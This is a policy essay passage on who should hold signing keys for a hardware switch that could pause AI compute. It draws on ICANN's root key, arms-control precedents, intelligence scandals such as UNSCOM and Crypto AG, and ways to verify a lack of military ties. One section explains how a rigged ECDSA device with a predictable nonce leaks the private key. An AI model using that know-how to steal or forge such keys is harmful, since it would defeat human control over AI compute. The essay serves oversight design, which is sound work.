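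The rule did not mention armed forces, so a serving army officer could apply even though a statistician at the Commerce Department could not. One of the first 21 volunteers was Vinton Cerf, who had worked on the internet's protocols at the Pentagon's research agency decades earlier. He had also chaired ICANN's board until 2007, so ICANN evidently cared more about present affiliations than past ones. The group included four Americans, one volunteer from China and one from Russia.

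The Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN lapse in 2016. PTI and Verisign now work under contracts with ICANN, and the present rule excludes people affiliated with any of the three. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, words the rule in two ways. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* bars people "directly affiliated" with the three organisations, while its criteria bar anyone from an organisation "affiliated with the root zone management process" and list the same three names in brackets. Neither page defines affiliation, but this matters little because it is usually obvious who works for one of the three.

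Removing the Commerce Department from the rule made sense because the department no longer supervised the key. The US government has no formal role in running the root, but it still has some power over the volunteers. They must keep valid documents to travel to the American sites, including a US visa if they need one, and the government could turn them away at the border.

ICANN also chooses the volunteers who check its work, even though the rule excludes it. This is probably tolerable for the root key, because ICANN publishes the volunteers' names and countries and would gain little from a compliant one. AI developers would gain a great deal from a compliant key holder, so a rule that bars them from holding a key should also bar them from choosing who does.

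### Excluding everyone with a stake in AI compute

An equivalent rule for AI would bar AI developers, chip makers and large users of compute from holding the key, regardless of their military ties. An AI company could no longer control the non-military key holder. The rule would also exclude any army with large data centres, because a pause would stop the army from using them. By analogy with the 2010 rule, it would also exclude government departments that supervise or promote the AI industry.

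Such a rule would be harder to write than ICANN's. ICANN had to name only three organizations, while thousands of companies have something to lose in AI, so the rule would have to define "large user" with a number. Suppose it barred any organization running more than 0.1 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. On Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips, the limit would be about 20,000. This would cover the leading developers and cloud companies but miss an army that rented all its computing power, so the rule would have to count rented chips too. It might still miss the users with the most to lose, since an army that runs its missile warning on 2,000 chips could be more desperate to keep them on than a bank with 20,000.

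Like defence ties, financial stakes should disqualify a key holder only above a minimum size. Otherwise almost nobody could hold a key, because anyone with an ordinary pension probably has a small stake in AI. Norway's state pension fund, for example, owns shares in Nvidia.

Some people would also profit from a pause. For example, an investor who had bet against chip makers' shares could make a lot of money if a key holder refused to sign. The bar should therefore cover financial stakes in either outcome, though such bets are easier to hide than a data centre.

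Strategic stakes are the hardest to classify. The defence ministry of a small NATO country might own almost no AI hardware and still want the machines to stay on, because it relies on American forces that use them. This ministry could hold the key if the rule counts only money and chips. Counting strategic interests as well would exclude most militaries again, which would recreate much of the clause the critics wanted to replace. The main difference is that the Swiss army might now qualify and many civilian ministries would not.

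### Choosing holders from rival states

Supporters of a balance among rivals would accept military key holders and rely on their distrust of each other. Arms control offers a precedent. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent years watching the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The American inspectors worked for a Defense Department agency, but they didn't need to be neutral because they had a strong reason to report any Soviet violation.

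Rivals could check the hardware in a similar way. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chip mechanisms that are fully open source and auditable, so that all parties to an agreement can trust them. Chinese and American engineers could each look for back doors planted by the other side.

Equal treatment of rivals also fits Buterin's politics. In *d/acc* he criticises the idea that the United States should win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits on its computers. He would rather limit everyone "on an equal footing". A rule that gave each side's military a key would treat the two sides equally.

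But a military key holder who refuses to sign switches off its own side's machines, whereas an inspector at Votkinsk who reported a violation embarrassed the Soviet Union without hurting the American army. Rivalry is therefore good protection against a secret exemption for one army, since the other army has a strong reason to block it, but it may do much less to start a pause that neither army wants.

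### What happens when key holders give in together

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence warrants a pause and three rival militaries hold the keys, each with a 0.4 chance of wrongly signing under pressure. Under the 3-of-3 rule, the machines keep running only if all three sign.

If the three holders decide independently, the chance that all of them give in is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. If a race gives them the same motive, so that they always give in together, the chance is 0.4. The system is then more than six times as likely to fail, even though each holder is no more likely to give in than before.

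Suppose a non-military body replaces one of the militaries. It decides independently and has a 0.15 chance of wrongly signing, while the two remaining militaries still have a 0.4 chance of giving in together. The chance of failure is then 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.06.

| Key holders | Chance that all three wrongly sign |
|---|---|
| Three militaries that decide independently | 0.064 |
| Three militaries that give in together | 0.4 |
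| Two militaries that give in together and an independent third military | 0.16 |
| Two militaries that give in together and an independent non-military body | 0.06 |
| Two militaries that give in together and a civilian agency that signs whenever they do | 0.4 |

The independent third military resists pressure no better than the others, but its independence alone cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.16. The further fall to 0.06 comes from assuming that a non-military body resists pressure better. The civilian agency in the last row, which might answer to the same president as one of the militaries, adds no protection. A non-military key holder helps only if it is also independent, or at least more resistant to pressure.

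These chances are for a single decision, but a pause needs a refusal every week. If they applied to each week of a year-long pause, the machines would run for an average of about 3 of the 52 weeks with a chance of 0.06, and about 21 weeks with a chance of 0.4. The pause might still be useful if the machines ran for three weeks, but 21 weeks would largely defeat its purpose.

Even a little shared pressure raises the risk substantially. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a crisis that makes all three militaries decide alike, and that they otherwise decide independently. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 0.13, which is double what it would be if they always decided independently.

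The root key's designers made a similar calculation. PTI assumes that 5 percent of its trusted people are dishonest and estimates the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key at less than one in a million. At that rate, the chance that at least three of a site's seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 percent. Misuse would also require four insiders, which makes the overall risk far smaller. But these figures hold only if each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. If all four insiders followed the same manager, the chance of all four taking part would be the 5 percent chance that the manager is dishonest, and the overall risk would rise to roughly 1 in 5,000.

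Independence is a more reasonable assumption for the volunteers. IANA lists seven officers at each site, each from a different country. They have different employers and governments, and control of a domain name would not decide a war for any of them.

Independence also makes mistaken halts more likely. If each of three holders has a 5 percent chance of refusing for a bad reason in a given year, the chance of at least one bad refusal is about 14 percent when they decide independently and 5 percent when they always make the same decision. Rival militaries may be especially prone to bad refusals, since each could refuse in order to hurt another.

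### Whether a race gives militaries the same motive

Defenders of Buterin's clause can accept this arithmetic and still argue that militaries are the holders most likely to give in together. In an AI race, each army fears what the other will build, so each wants its own computers on. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a troubling precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left underground tests legal. Both countries then carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Both wanted to continue testing because they were bitter rivals.

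The critics can reasonably answer that Buterin's switch changes the incentives. A country that gave up nuclear testing on its own would have fallen behind, but a missing signature stops everyone's machines at once. An army losing the race might welcome a pause, because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. The leader would then want to sign and its rival would want to refuse, so the pause would start easily, perhaps even when there was no danger.

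This depends on each army believing that the other's machines will stop. An army that suspects its rival of running hidden chips has the usual reason to keep its own on. It also depends on the armies agreeing about who is ahead. If each thinks it is winning, both will want to sign.

The defenders' argument is stronger, mainly because treaty drafters would have to choose the key holders years before anyone knew who was leading. A balance of rivals might work well in some races and fail completely in others. A holder outside the race is a safer choice, although "outside the race" isn't quite the same as "non-military". The Swiss army is outside the race, for example, while the American and Chinese industry ministries are in it despite being civilian.

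The non-military label has one practical advantage, which is that anyone can check it by reading the holder's charter. There is no record from which to estimate whether two holders would give in together, because nobody has ever faced this decision. It seems sensible to keep the non-military requirement as a rough first filter and add two conditions. The holder should have no substantial stake in AI compute, and no government that can direct another key holder should be able to direct this one.

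### Letting defence bodies advise without a key

Defence bodies know how to protect secrets from foreign spies, and they have information about weapons and attackers that civilians lack. If militaries are excluded, a key holder without their help might have its key stolen or fail to recognise a dangerous model.

The root key suggests that civilians can handle much of the security themselves. PTI protects its signing equipment with at least four tiers of physical security, records entry on video and requires more than one person for every sensitive task. No one is known to have stolen the root key since ICANN began using it in 2010. An AI key would attract more determined thieves, though. If militaries held the other two keys and one of them stole the non-military key, they could sign whenever they liked.

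Knowledge of threats is harder to replace, but an adviser doesn't need a key to share it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) assigns one team to conduct internal audits and advise the policy-setting body on security. PTI's practice statement bars audit staff from taking part in the shared control of the key. A defence body could similarly brief the key holder and comment on the evidence without ever signing.

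Secret advice can give the adviser control over the key holder. If only a defence agency has seen the evidence about a model and says the model is harmless, the key holder has no way to check. Taking advice from rival states would help, because Chinese analysts would have a reason to challenge an American agency that played down a danger in an American model. But both states might play it down if they both wanted their machines on, so the key holder must be free to refuse on public evidence alone.

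Help with physical security is riskier than help with evidence, because an agency that tests a vault for weaknesses learns how to break into it. The key holder could use civilian auditors for that work and accept only general warnings from defence bodies about likely attackers.

### Results for the four test cases

| Body | Exclusion by interest | Balance among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Passes, with a small stake to declare | Acceptable, but not a rival to anyone |
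| US Department of Energy | Fails | Acceptable if a rival state's body also holds a key |
| China National Space Administration | Probably fails | Acceptable if a rival state's body also holds a key |
| Root-key volunteers | Depends on each person's employer and investments | Acceptable, but they represent no state |

The IAEA neither builds AI nor makes chips, but it has a less obvious stake because it exists partly to promote nuclear power, which AI companies are now eager to buy. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for its data centres. This interest is much weaker than an AI developer's, and the agency could declare it. The governments on the IAEA's board have larger stakes, since the United States and China both have AI industries to protect. Their distrust of each other gives the agency some internal balance among rivals, but they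 might still agree to keep the machines on.

The Department of Energy fails the interest test even if we ignore its warheads, because it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and would lose the use of any with the trusted chip. In a balance of rivals, its Chinese counterpart could be the space agency, which probably doesn't use many AI chips but belongs to the industry ministry, which promotes China's AI and chip companies. A rule modelled on the 2010 bar would exclude the space agency for much the same reason that ICANN excluded the Commerce Department.

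If rivalry is the only safeguard, the US Department of Energy and the Chinese space agency could both hold keys, and neither government could secretly exempt its own data centres. But if both governments wanted to keep computing, a pause would depend entirely on the third key holder.

The root-key volunteers would need new eligibility rules, because the present ones do not cover interests in AI. In 2010 Cerf was a vice-president of Google, which now develops both AI models and chips, so a rule for AI keys would exclude anyone in that job. The volunteers provide protection because they have many unrelated employers and governments, which makes them closer to the independence in the calculation than two rival armies would be. They do not form a balance of rivals, since China has one recovery key holder and the only Russian volunteer left the group in 2023.

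## Whether intelligence ties should disqualify a key holder

A rule that excludes only military bodies would bar some intelligence services while allowing very similar ones. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ both intercept foreign communications, and they have shared much of what they collect since the 1940s. But the rule would exclude the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, and allow GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary. It would also exclude Russia's GRU, the intelligence directorate of its general staff, but allow the CIA and China's Ministry of State Security, which are civilian, at least on paper.

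The difficult cases are likely to be outwardly independent bodies with some link to an intelligence service, rather than agencies such as the CIA itself. An institute that took money from the NSA would have a tie to a defence establishment, but if it took money from the CIA instead, it could truthfully deny having one because the CIA is a civilian agency. The control test is harder to evade because it covers a state that acts for military ends through a civilian service. Applying it would still require showing what the state's ends were, and intelligence services keep those secret.

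### How export law classifies intelligence services

American export officials have had to decide whether intelligence agencies count as military, because companies need a licence to sell certain goods to foreign military users. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses two definitions. The broad one, in *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, includes the armed services, the national police and "government intelligence or reconnaissance organizations" among "military end users". The narrow one, in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers only the intelligence arms of the armed services and national guard. It lists Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, but not China's Ministry of State Security.

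Any service that fits the narrow definition is excluded from the broad one. Oddly, this makes China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, a "military end user", while the GRU is a "military-intelligence end user". The second label brings stricter licensing. An exporter needs a licence to send the ministry goods from a published list, but needs one to send the Joint Staff's bureau anything the export rules cover. In both cases, officials start from a presumption of refusal.

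The broad definition also applies to countries that are not adversaries. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras* uses nearly the same wording and, for a few types of specialised camera, applies it to every country except Australia, Canada and Britain. Germany's civilian foreign intelligence service, the BND, would therefore count as a "military end-user" of those cameras.

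The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed removing government intelligence organisations from the definition of a military end user. Civilian and military intelligence services would together form a new class of "intelligence end users", covering 45 countries that include China and Russia. The class would also include private bodies that perform functions for a service, such as surveillance or analysis. Congress had already separated intelligence from the military in a December 2022 law that let the Bureau restrict Americans' dealings with foreign "military, security, or intelligence services".

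The proposal had not taken effect by the summer of 2026. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a copy of the regulations last checked for updates on July 11, still has the old military-intelligence rule and no section for intelligence users in general. The list of restricted goods that the proposal would abolish was still in force in late August, according to CustomsMobile's *List of Items Subject to the Military End Use or End User*. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* still includes the proposal among the proposed rules that the Commerce Department expects to issue within a year. An earlier agenda had given August 2025 as the date.

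If drafters based a treaty's non-military clause on the current American definition of a military end user, the clause would exclude the Ministry of State Security. The proposed definition would not exclude it unless the drafters also copied the separate class for intelligence. Writing "military or intelligence" would be safer than relying on "military" to cover both.

### The Qihoo 360 entry

The Pentagon's June 2026 list of Chinese military companies includes Qihoo 360, a company best known for antivirus software. The Federal Register notice cites its affiliations with the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, and calls it a contributor to China's defence industrial base on the same grounds. The notice alleges no link to the army. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the published reasons for the listings name Chinese security and law-enforcement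 bodies as well as the PLA.

Qihoo 360's entry is weak evidence of how much an intelligence tie counts by itself. Affiliation with the industry ministry was enough for the Pentagon to label Alibaba and Baidu military-civil fusion contributors, so it could probably have listed Qihoo 360 without mentioning the intelligence ministry. The notice doesn't describe any of the three companies' ministry links.

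A Western version of this criterion would cover many companies. In-Q-Tel, a fund the CIA helped set up in 1999, has invested in hundreds of technology firms. China's foreign ministry has called the Pentagon's list discriminatory, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A rule for key holders that barred partners of the Ministry of State Security but ignored partners of the CIA would deserve the same complaint.

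### US intelligence and the weapons inspectors in Iraq

The most worrying precedent for an international key holder is the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had a disarmament mandate and belonged to no country's armed forces, so it would have passed the status test. Many of its inspectors were on loan from governments that still employed them.

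In January 1999 American officials confirmed that the United States had used the UN inspections to listen to Iraq's security services. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported nearly three years of intermittent monitoring with equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. The Clinton administration said that UNSCOM had asked for the help and that UN resolutions called for it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington gave the intercepts that bore on disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept other material for itself. Officials defended this by saying that the units hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so listening for information about the weapons would also pick up information about him.

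That March, Gellman (1999) described a second operation that was much worse for the UN. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they were reported to have hidden antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM supposedly neither knew of this nor benefited from it. The evidence came from unnamed officials and classified documents, and Washington never publicly accepted the account. A White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told about the operation.

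Other parts of the story are also unsettled. Newspapers reported that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, claimed that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Reporters disagreed about which agency was responsible. Vest and Madsen (1999) point out that the New York Times described a single CIA spy, while Time described several operatives from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. Under a literal non-military rule, the agency involved would determine whether UNSCOM had a forbidden tie, although it made no difference to the Iraqis or to the damage UNSCOM suffered.

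The people in charge of an organisation may be unable to find out whether an intelligence service is using it. When the first story appeared, Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said the UN had "no evidence of any kind", only rumours, and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations. Two days later the Washington Post reported that American and UN officials had confirmed the monitoring. In the same statement, the spokesman explained that UNSCOM had access to classified American intelligence but Annan and his staff did not (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). Annan was therefore relying on UNSCOM's word about its own activities.

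The affair hastened UNSCOM's end. RFE/RL reported in January 1999 that France wanted inspectors who were not on loan from governments, and in March a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN. Its chairman, Hans Blix, still accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give none in return. The new commission is a good model for a key holder. UNSCOM had good reason to accept intelligence, and most of the trouble came from letting the same governments supply the staff, install the equipment and take information away.

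### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to well over a hundred governments. The CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought it in 1970 and sold many customers machines with weakened encryption so that the agencies could read their messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists published the story in February 2020, using internal histories of the operation. American and German officials did not dispute that the histories were authentic.

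Switzerland's parliament investigated and confirmed the main points. SecurityWeek reported that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had benefited from sharing information with them. The Swiss Parliament (2020) found that the defence ministry did not inform the cabinet until November 2019. The service's new director, whose predecessor had told him nothing, had ordered a review that summer, but the service then only played the case down. Defence ministry staff had destroyed files between 2011 and 2014, according to Swissinfo. What earlier ministers knew is less clear. Documents from the operation indicate that Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the early 1990s, was told about it, but he denies this.

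Crypto AG would have passed a literal non-military test, since its owners were two civilian intelligence services. Its Swiss address helped sell its machines, because customers assumed that a company from a neutral country would not take sides. The Swiss army seemed a plausible key holder for much the same reason. Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned it, so interviewing them would have revealed little.

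The closest danger for an AI key is a rigged signing device. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the device combines the private key *d* with a secret number *k*, which it should choose afresh each time. It publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is a number calculated from the message, then in the method's modular arithmetic

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Everyone can see *r*, *s* and *h*. Anyone who can also predict *k* can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

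d = (s × k − h) ÷ r

A manufacturer working for an intelligence service could make *k* predictable to that service and random to everybody else. One published signature would then let the service steal the key, and Buterin's blockchain safeguard would publish a new signature every week. If the other two holders wanted to run the machines during a pause, the service could supply the missing signature. The chips would accept it, though the real holder would see it and could protest.

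A partial defence is to use a signature method that calculates *k* from the message and the private key, so that two honest devices with the same key produce identical signatures for the same message. Engineers from rival countries could load the same throwaway keys into devices from different makers and compare the results. The risk exists whether or not the key holder itself has intelligence ties, so a rule against such ties would need to cover its suppliers too.

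### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

The IAEA has faced similar, unproven accusations. In June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. Iranian media published documents, supposedly taken from Israel, that were meant to show the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, coordinating with Israeli officials. In July Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left.

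Grossi rejected the charge of bias and said the agency's reporting gave no basis for military action. His response does not settle the claim about leaks. The agency can't show that none of its staff ever passed on a name, so the claim would be hard to disprove even if false. No independent investigation has confirmed the Iranian documents. The accusation also suited Iran, which wanted a reason to keep inspectors out.

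A government that wanted its data centres back could accuse a key holder of spying in the same way. If an accusation were enough to disqualify the holder, any large state could remove one that refused to sign. Requiring proof, however, could have let a holder like Crypto AG keep its key for decades. A treaty could send such complaints to a panel from several countries and let the holder keep the key until the panel decides.

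### The case for barring all intelligence ties

Buterin wanted one key holder that lacked a military's motive to keep its own computers running, but civilian intelligence services share that motive. In 2013 the CIA agreed to pay Amazon about $600 million for cloud computing, and a pause would stop any such service that ran on chips with the switch. Governments also tend to exempt militaries and intelligence services together, as the EU did when it left defence and national-security uses out of its AI Act. On this view, Buterin used "military" as shorthand for the secret and armed parts of the state, and reading the word literally would defeat his purpose.

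The other reason for a wide exclusion is that intelligence ties can be secret. A defence grant appears in somebody's accounts, but an intelligence service may hide its role even from the holder's own directors. Outsiders can't tell a harmless link from a harmful one, so supporters of a wide exclusion would rather forbid them all. Their rule would also be easier to apply, because nobody would have to judge the purpose of a secret relationship.

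Intelligence services also steal keys as part of their normal work. In 2015 the Intercept published leaked documents describing a joint operation by GCHQ and the NSA against Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards, to obtain the keys that protect mobile calls. Gemalto said an intrusion had probably happened, but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. The example supports treating civilian and military services alike, since one of each worked together here. It gives less support to barring key holders with intelligence ties, because the services broke in from outside. Excluding former spies would make theft by an insider harder, but would leave the holder about as exposed to hackers.

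### Why a key holder may need intelligence services

Opponents of disqualification can reply that a key holder without access to intelligence may not know when to refuse. A developer could hide a dangerous training run or the theft of a model, and intercepted messages might be the first sign of either. Intelligence has helped nuclear inspectors. Israeli agents took Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Israel shared material with the IAEA. Inspectors later found traces of undeclared uranium at Turquzabad, a site Israel had identified.

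Governments also supply bad intelligence. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff soon found that the documents were forged, and its director general told the Security Council before the invasion. The IAEA could use intelligence without obeying the governments that supplied it because the agency had experts who could test it. A key holder would need AI experts who could do the same, or at least the right to ask a second country's experts to examine the material.

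Staff vetting creates a more awkward dependence on government. A foreign intelligence service might try to recruit anyone who guards the key, so the holder has to check its staff's finances, contacts and past employment. Governments are much better at this than private bodies, but in the United States a Defense Department agency carries out most of the federal government's background checks. An American who needed a clearance to read secret evidence would probably go through that agency, and officials could later revoke the clearance. A strict ban on military or intelligence ties would exclude this person because the agency had vetted them.

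The holder could do its own basic vetting, ask two rival governments to report any concerns, and make the final decision itself. Each government would have a reason to expose the other's agents, but either might invent an objection to someone it found too independent.

### Which links to forbid

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all ties to an intelligence service as the same. Receiving intelligence gives the holder information, and employing a former officer brings in that person's experience and perhaps their loyalties, but taking instructions lets the service influence whether the holder signs.

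| Link to an intelligence service | Under a wide exclusion | Under a narrow exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving intelligence | Barred, unless the holder can publish it | Allowed, if nothing flows back |
| Employing former officers | Barred from any work on the key | Allowed after a waiting period |
| Taking instructions | Barred | Barred |

Both sides should count a seconded officer as someone who takes instructions, because the officer's employer can still give orders and decide on the officer's next promotion. They should treat a company secretly owned by an intelligence service the same way. The Crypto AG case supports this narrow rule as strongly as any wider one, since the problem was who owned the company.

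Former intelligence officers are harder to judge. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he stopped running the NSA. He no longer took orders from the agency, but a key holder that hired someone so recently retired would struggle to convince Beijing of that. Washington would have the same doubt about a former officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and China's National Intelligence Law also still obliges its citizens to help with intelligence work. A waiting period of several years seems reasonable for anyone who approves signatures. It matters less for an engineer who maintains the alarms, as long as that engineer can't reach the key alone.

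The narrow exclusion is the better rule, as long as it covers civilian and military services equally. A wide exclusion would leave the holder unaware of some of the dangers it exists to stop, and the extra bans would not have exposed the hidden antennas in Iraq or the owners of Crypto AG. The holder should record who supplied each piece of intelligence and send back only questions. Unlike UNSCOM, it should also buy and install its own equipment.

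Under that rule, the IAEA could hold a key if it kept seconded staff out of signing decisions. The US Department of Energy could not, because its intelligence office is part of the US intelligence community. China's space agency has no known intelligence role, but it would still fail the control test. The root-key volunteers would have to declare any past intelligence work, which some former officers have promised their governments never to reveal.

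## Whether a lack of military ties can be verified

Every test for a non-military key holder requires an assessor to show that a tie does not exist. One signed contract can prove a tie, but a long search that finds nothing may mean either that the body has no ties or only that the assessor looked in the wrong places. For example, a former intelligence officer who has promised never to reveal that work might fill in a disclosure form exactly as someone who never did any would.

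How much an outsider can check depends on the kind of tie. Charters are usually public, and many countries also publish budgets, government contracts and the careers of senior officials. Outsiders can see little of classified work or of an owner who hides behind other companies, as the CIA did at Crypto AG. An informal instruction may leave no trace. The status test therefore relies mainly on public facts, while the control test depends partly on private conversations.

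### How researchers trace defence links

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs one of the most detailed public databases of defence links. Joske (2019), in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, describes how he and his colleagues built it, mainly from the Chinese-language websites of universities and government agencies. They looked for several kinds of evidence:

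- security credentials, which let a university take part in classified weapons projects and come in three levels, roughly top secret, secret and confidential
- agreements that give SASTIND, the defence-industry agency, a part in developing a university (101 agreements covering 61 universities)
- laboratories for defence research (more than 160 in civilian universities)
- the share of research money that goes to defence (52 percent at the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2018)
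- graduates' first jobs (just under 30 percent of employed graduates from seven universities under the industry ministry went into defence research)

Much of this was easy to find because the universities were proud of it. The Beijing Institute of Technology, for example, announced on its website that it had passed the examination for its security credentials. A body that wanted to hold an AI key would have a reason to hide its military ties, so the same search would probably find less.

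Careers and addresses can reveal links that an organisation plays down. The China Society for Human Rights Studies describes itself as non-governmental. *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations* (Viana David, 2025) points out that the society's president used to head the government of Tibet. It also traces the copyright on the society's website logo to a company at the same Beijing address as the State Council's Information Office. These links are to the government and the Communist Party, but an assessor could look for military links in the same way.

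ASPI rates most institutions in the database as low, medium, high or very high risk. Its researchers calculate the rating from a matrix of factors, such as the number of defence laboratories and any known espionage, and sometimes consider other factors too. They rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of its links to China's territorial ambitions at sea. That rating is a reasonable warning for a foreign partner, but having such links isn't quite the same as working for the navy.

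In 2019 ASPI's database had 92 institutions in the very high category, 23 in the high one and 44 in the lower two. Of the 92, 72 were military institutions, security agencies or defence conglomerates. These are obviously unsuitable as non-military key holders, so the ratings are more useful for the 87 civilian universities. But even the lowest rating does not mean "no ties", because ASPI included institutions for their military or security links or for known connections to espionage or human rights abuses. A university missing from the database may have no such ties, or ASPI may not have examined it.

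### What the tracker can miss

Official English names hide some military links. Joske found 53 defence laboratories approved by China's education ministry. English translations almost always present them as ordinary ministry laboratories, sometimes with "B-category" added. One of them, at Wuhan University, has been accused of carrying out cyberattacks for the PLA, and the university left it off its main list of laboratories. An assessor who read only English would probably miss it.

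ASPI also covers China's 12 main defence conglomerates, but not their hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries or any private suppliers. The study of Chinese military AI contracts fills part of that gap, though only for unclassified work.

A finding of no military ties can go out of date quickly. SASTIND and other agencies finalised at least 38 of the 101 agreements in 2016, so a university that had no such agreement when an assessor checked it in 2015 might have had one a year later. Assessors would need to repeat their checks for as long as a body held a key.

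Checks for military ties may be harder to repeat than to do once. After ASPI published the tracker, some of the Chinese government and university pages it cited disappeared. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) keeps the broken links because some are the last public evidence of facts such as a university's security clearance. Anyone vetting candidates for an AI key should therefore save copies of the candidates' websites before announcing their names.

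The checker's own ties matter too. The US State Department helped pay for the tracker's launch, and Australia's Department of Defence provides part of ASPI's funding, so ASPI itself would fail a broad test for military ties. This gives Beijing a reason to reject any finding it can't check independently, even if the finding is correct. A paywall makes checking harder, since only three of the more than 180 profiles are free, according to ASPI's *Help & Support*.

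### Applying the same method to other countries

Researchers could use much of this method elsewhere. The US government, for instance, publishes a database of its contracts and grants, and surveys universities on how much of their research money comes from the Defense Department. But the database omits classified contracts, and other countries publish far less. If assessors relied on public records, an organization in a secretive country would appear to have fewer military ties than a similar one in an open country.

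It would be fairer to make every candidate open its records. The assessors would need its full accounts, the original source of each large payment, and the past employers of everyone who could access the key. They would also need to interview staff in private. The host government would have to promise not to prosecute anyone for answering, since an honest answer about secret work could otherwise be a crime.

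Classified work would still be hard to check, because governments are unlikely to show it to a rival's assessors. It may be simpler to bar any organization that does classified projects for a government. Assessors could then check whether an organization is cleared for such work without learning what the work is. In China, more than 150 universities had credentials for classified work by November 2017. The bar should not cover clearances that only let staff read secret evidence, or the key holder would lose access to intelligence it might need.

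The work this requires would vary considerably between the test cases. The IAEA already has outside auditors and could open most of its staff records, although its confidential inspection files would need protection. China's space agency would have to produce a detailed budget for the first time. For the root-key volunteers, assessors would mostly need each person's employer, income and past service, which is much less work than auditing an agency. The US Department of Energy needs no investigation, because its founding law covers its warhead work.

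### Two problems of proof in the DJI appeal

In August 2026, a US court ruled on the drone maker DJI's appeal over its place on the Pentagon's list. The judges had to decide what counts as adequate evidence of a military tie and how much of that evidence the government could keep secret, though the case did not involve a key holder.

The Pentagon inferred from a news article that DJI was receiving state help as an officially recognised technology centre. DJI argued that the article showed only that it was eligible for that help. Garcia accepted the inference because the article described benefits that centres "enjoy", not ones they could apply for, and a company would normally use a lower tax rate on imported equipment if it could. DJI had also sought and received other subsidies.

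The inference is sensible, because few companies turn down a tax break. But the court asked only whether a reasonable person might accept the evidence, a standard it called "not high", and said it would uphold such findings even if it might have decided differently. If 95 percent of the 1,636 recognised centres took the benefits, the same inference would be wrong for about 82 of them.

The court dismissed the denial by DJI's lawyers as a "self-serving assertion". Assessors for an AI key could get better evidence than either side in that case by asking candidates for tax returns and bank records. If a candidate refused to supply them, the assessors could fairly assume that the candidate had military ties.

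The other problem was secrecy. The Pentagon had redacted its reasons for finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. District Judge Paul Friedman upheld the finding without reading the unredacted version, relying on the government's arguments in court and on other parts of the report. The appeals court reversed that part of his ruling because judges must assess an agency's decision by the reasons the agency itself gave. The redacted reasons might have been unrelated to the facts the government's lawyers cited later.

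Friedman can now decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of the secret version. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. Even if DJI won, it would still be on the June 2026 list, which gives different reasons.

*DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the appeals court's remark that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the finding. If Washington rejected a Chinese key holder on similar grounds, Beijing could reasonably make the same complaint.

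### Using one state's secrets as evidence

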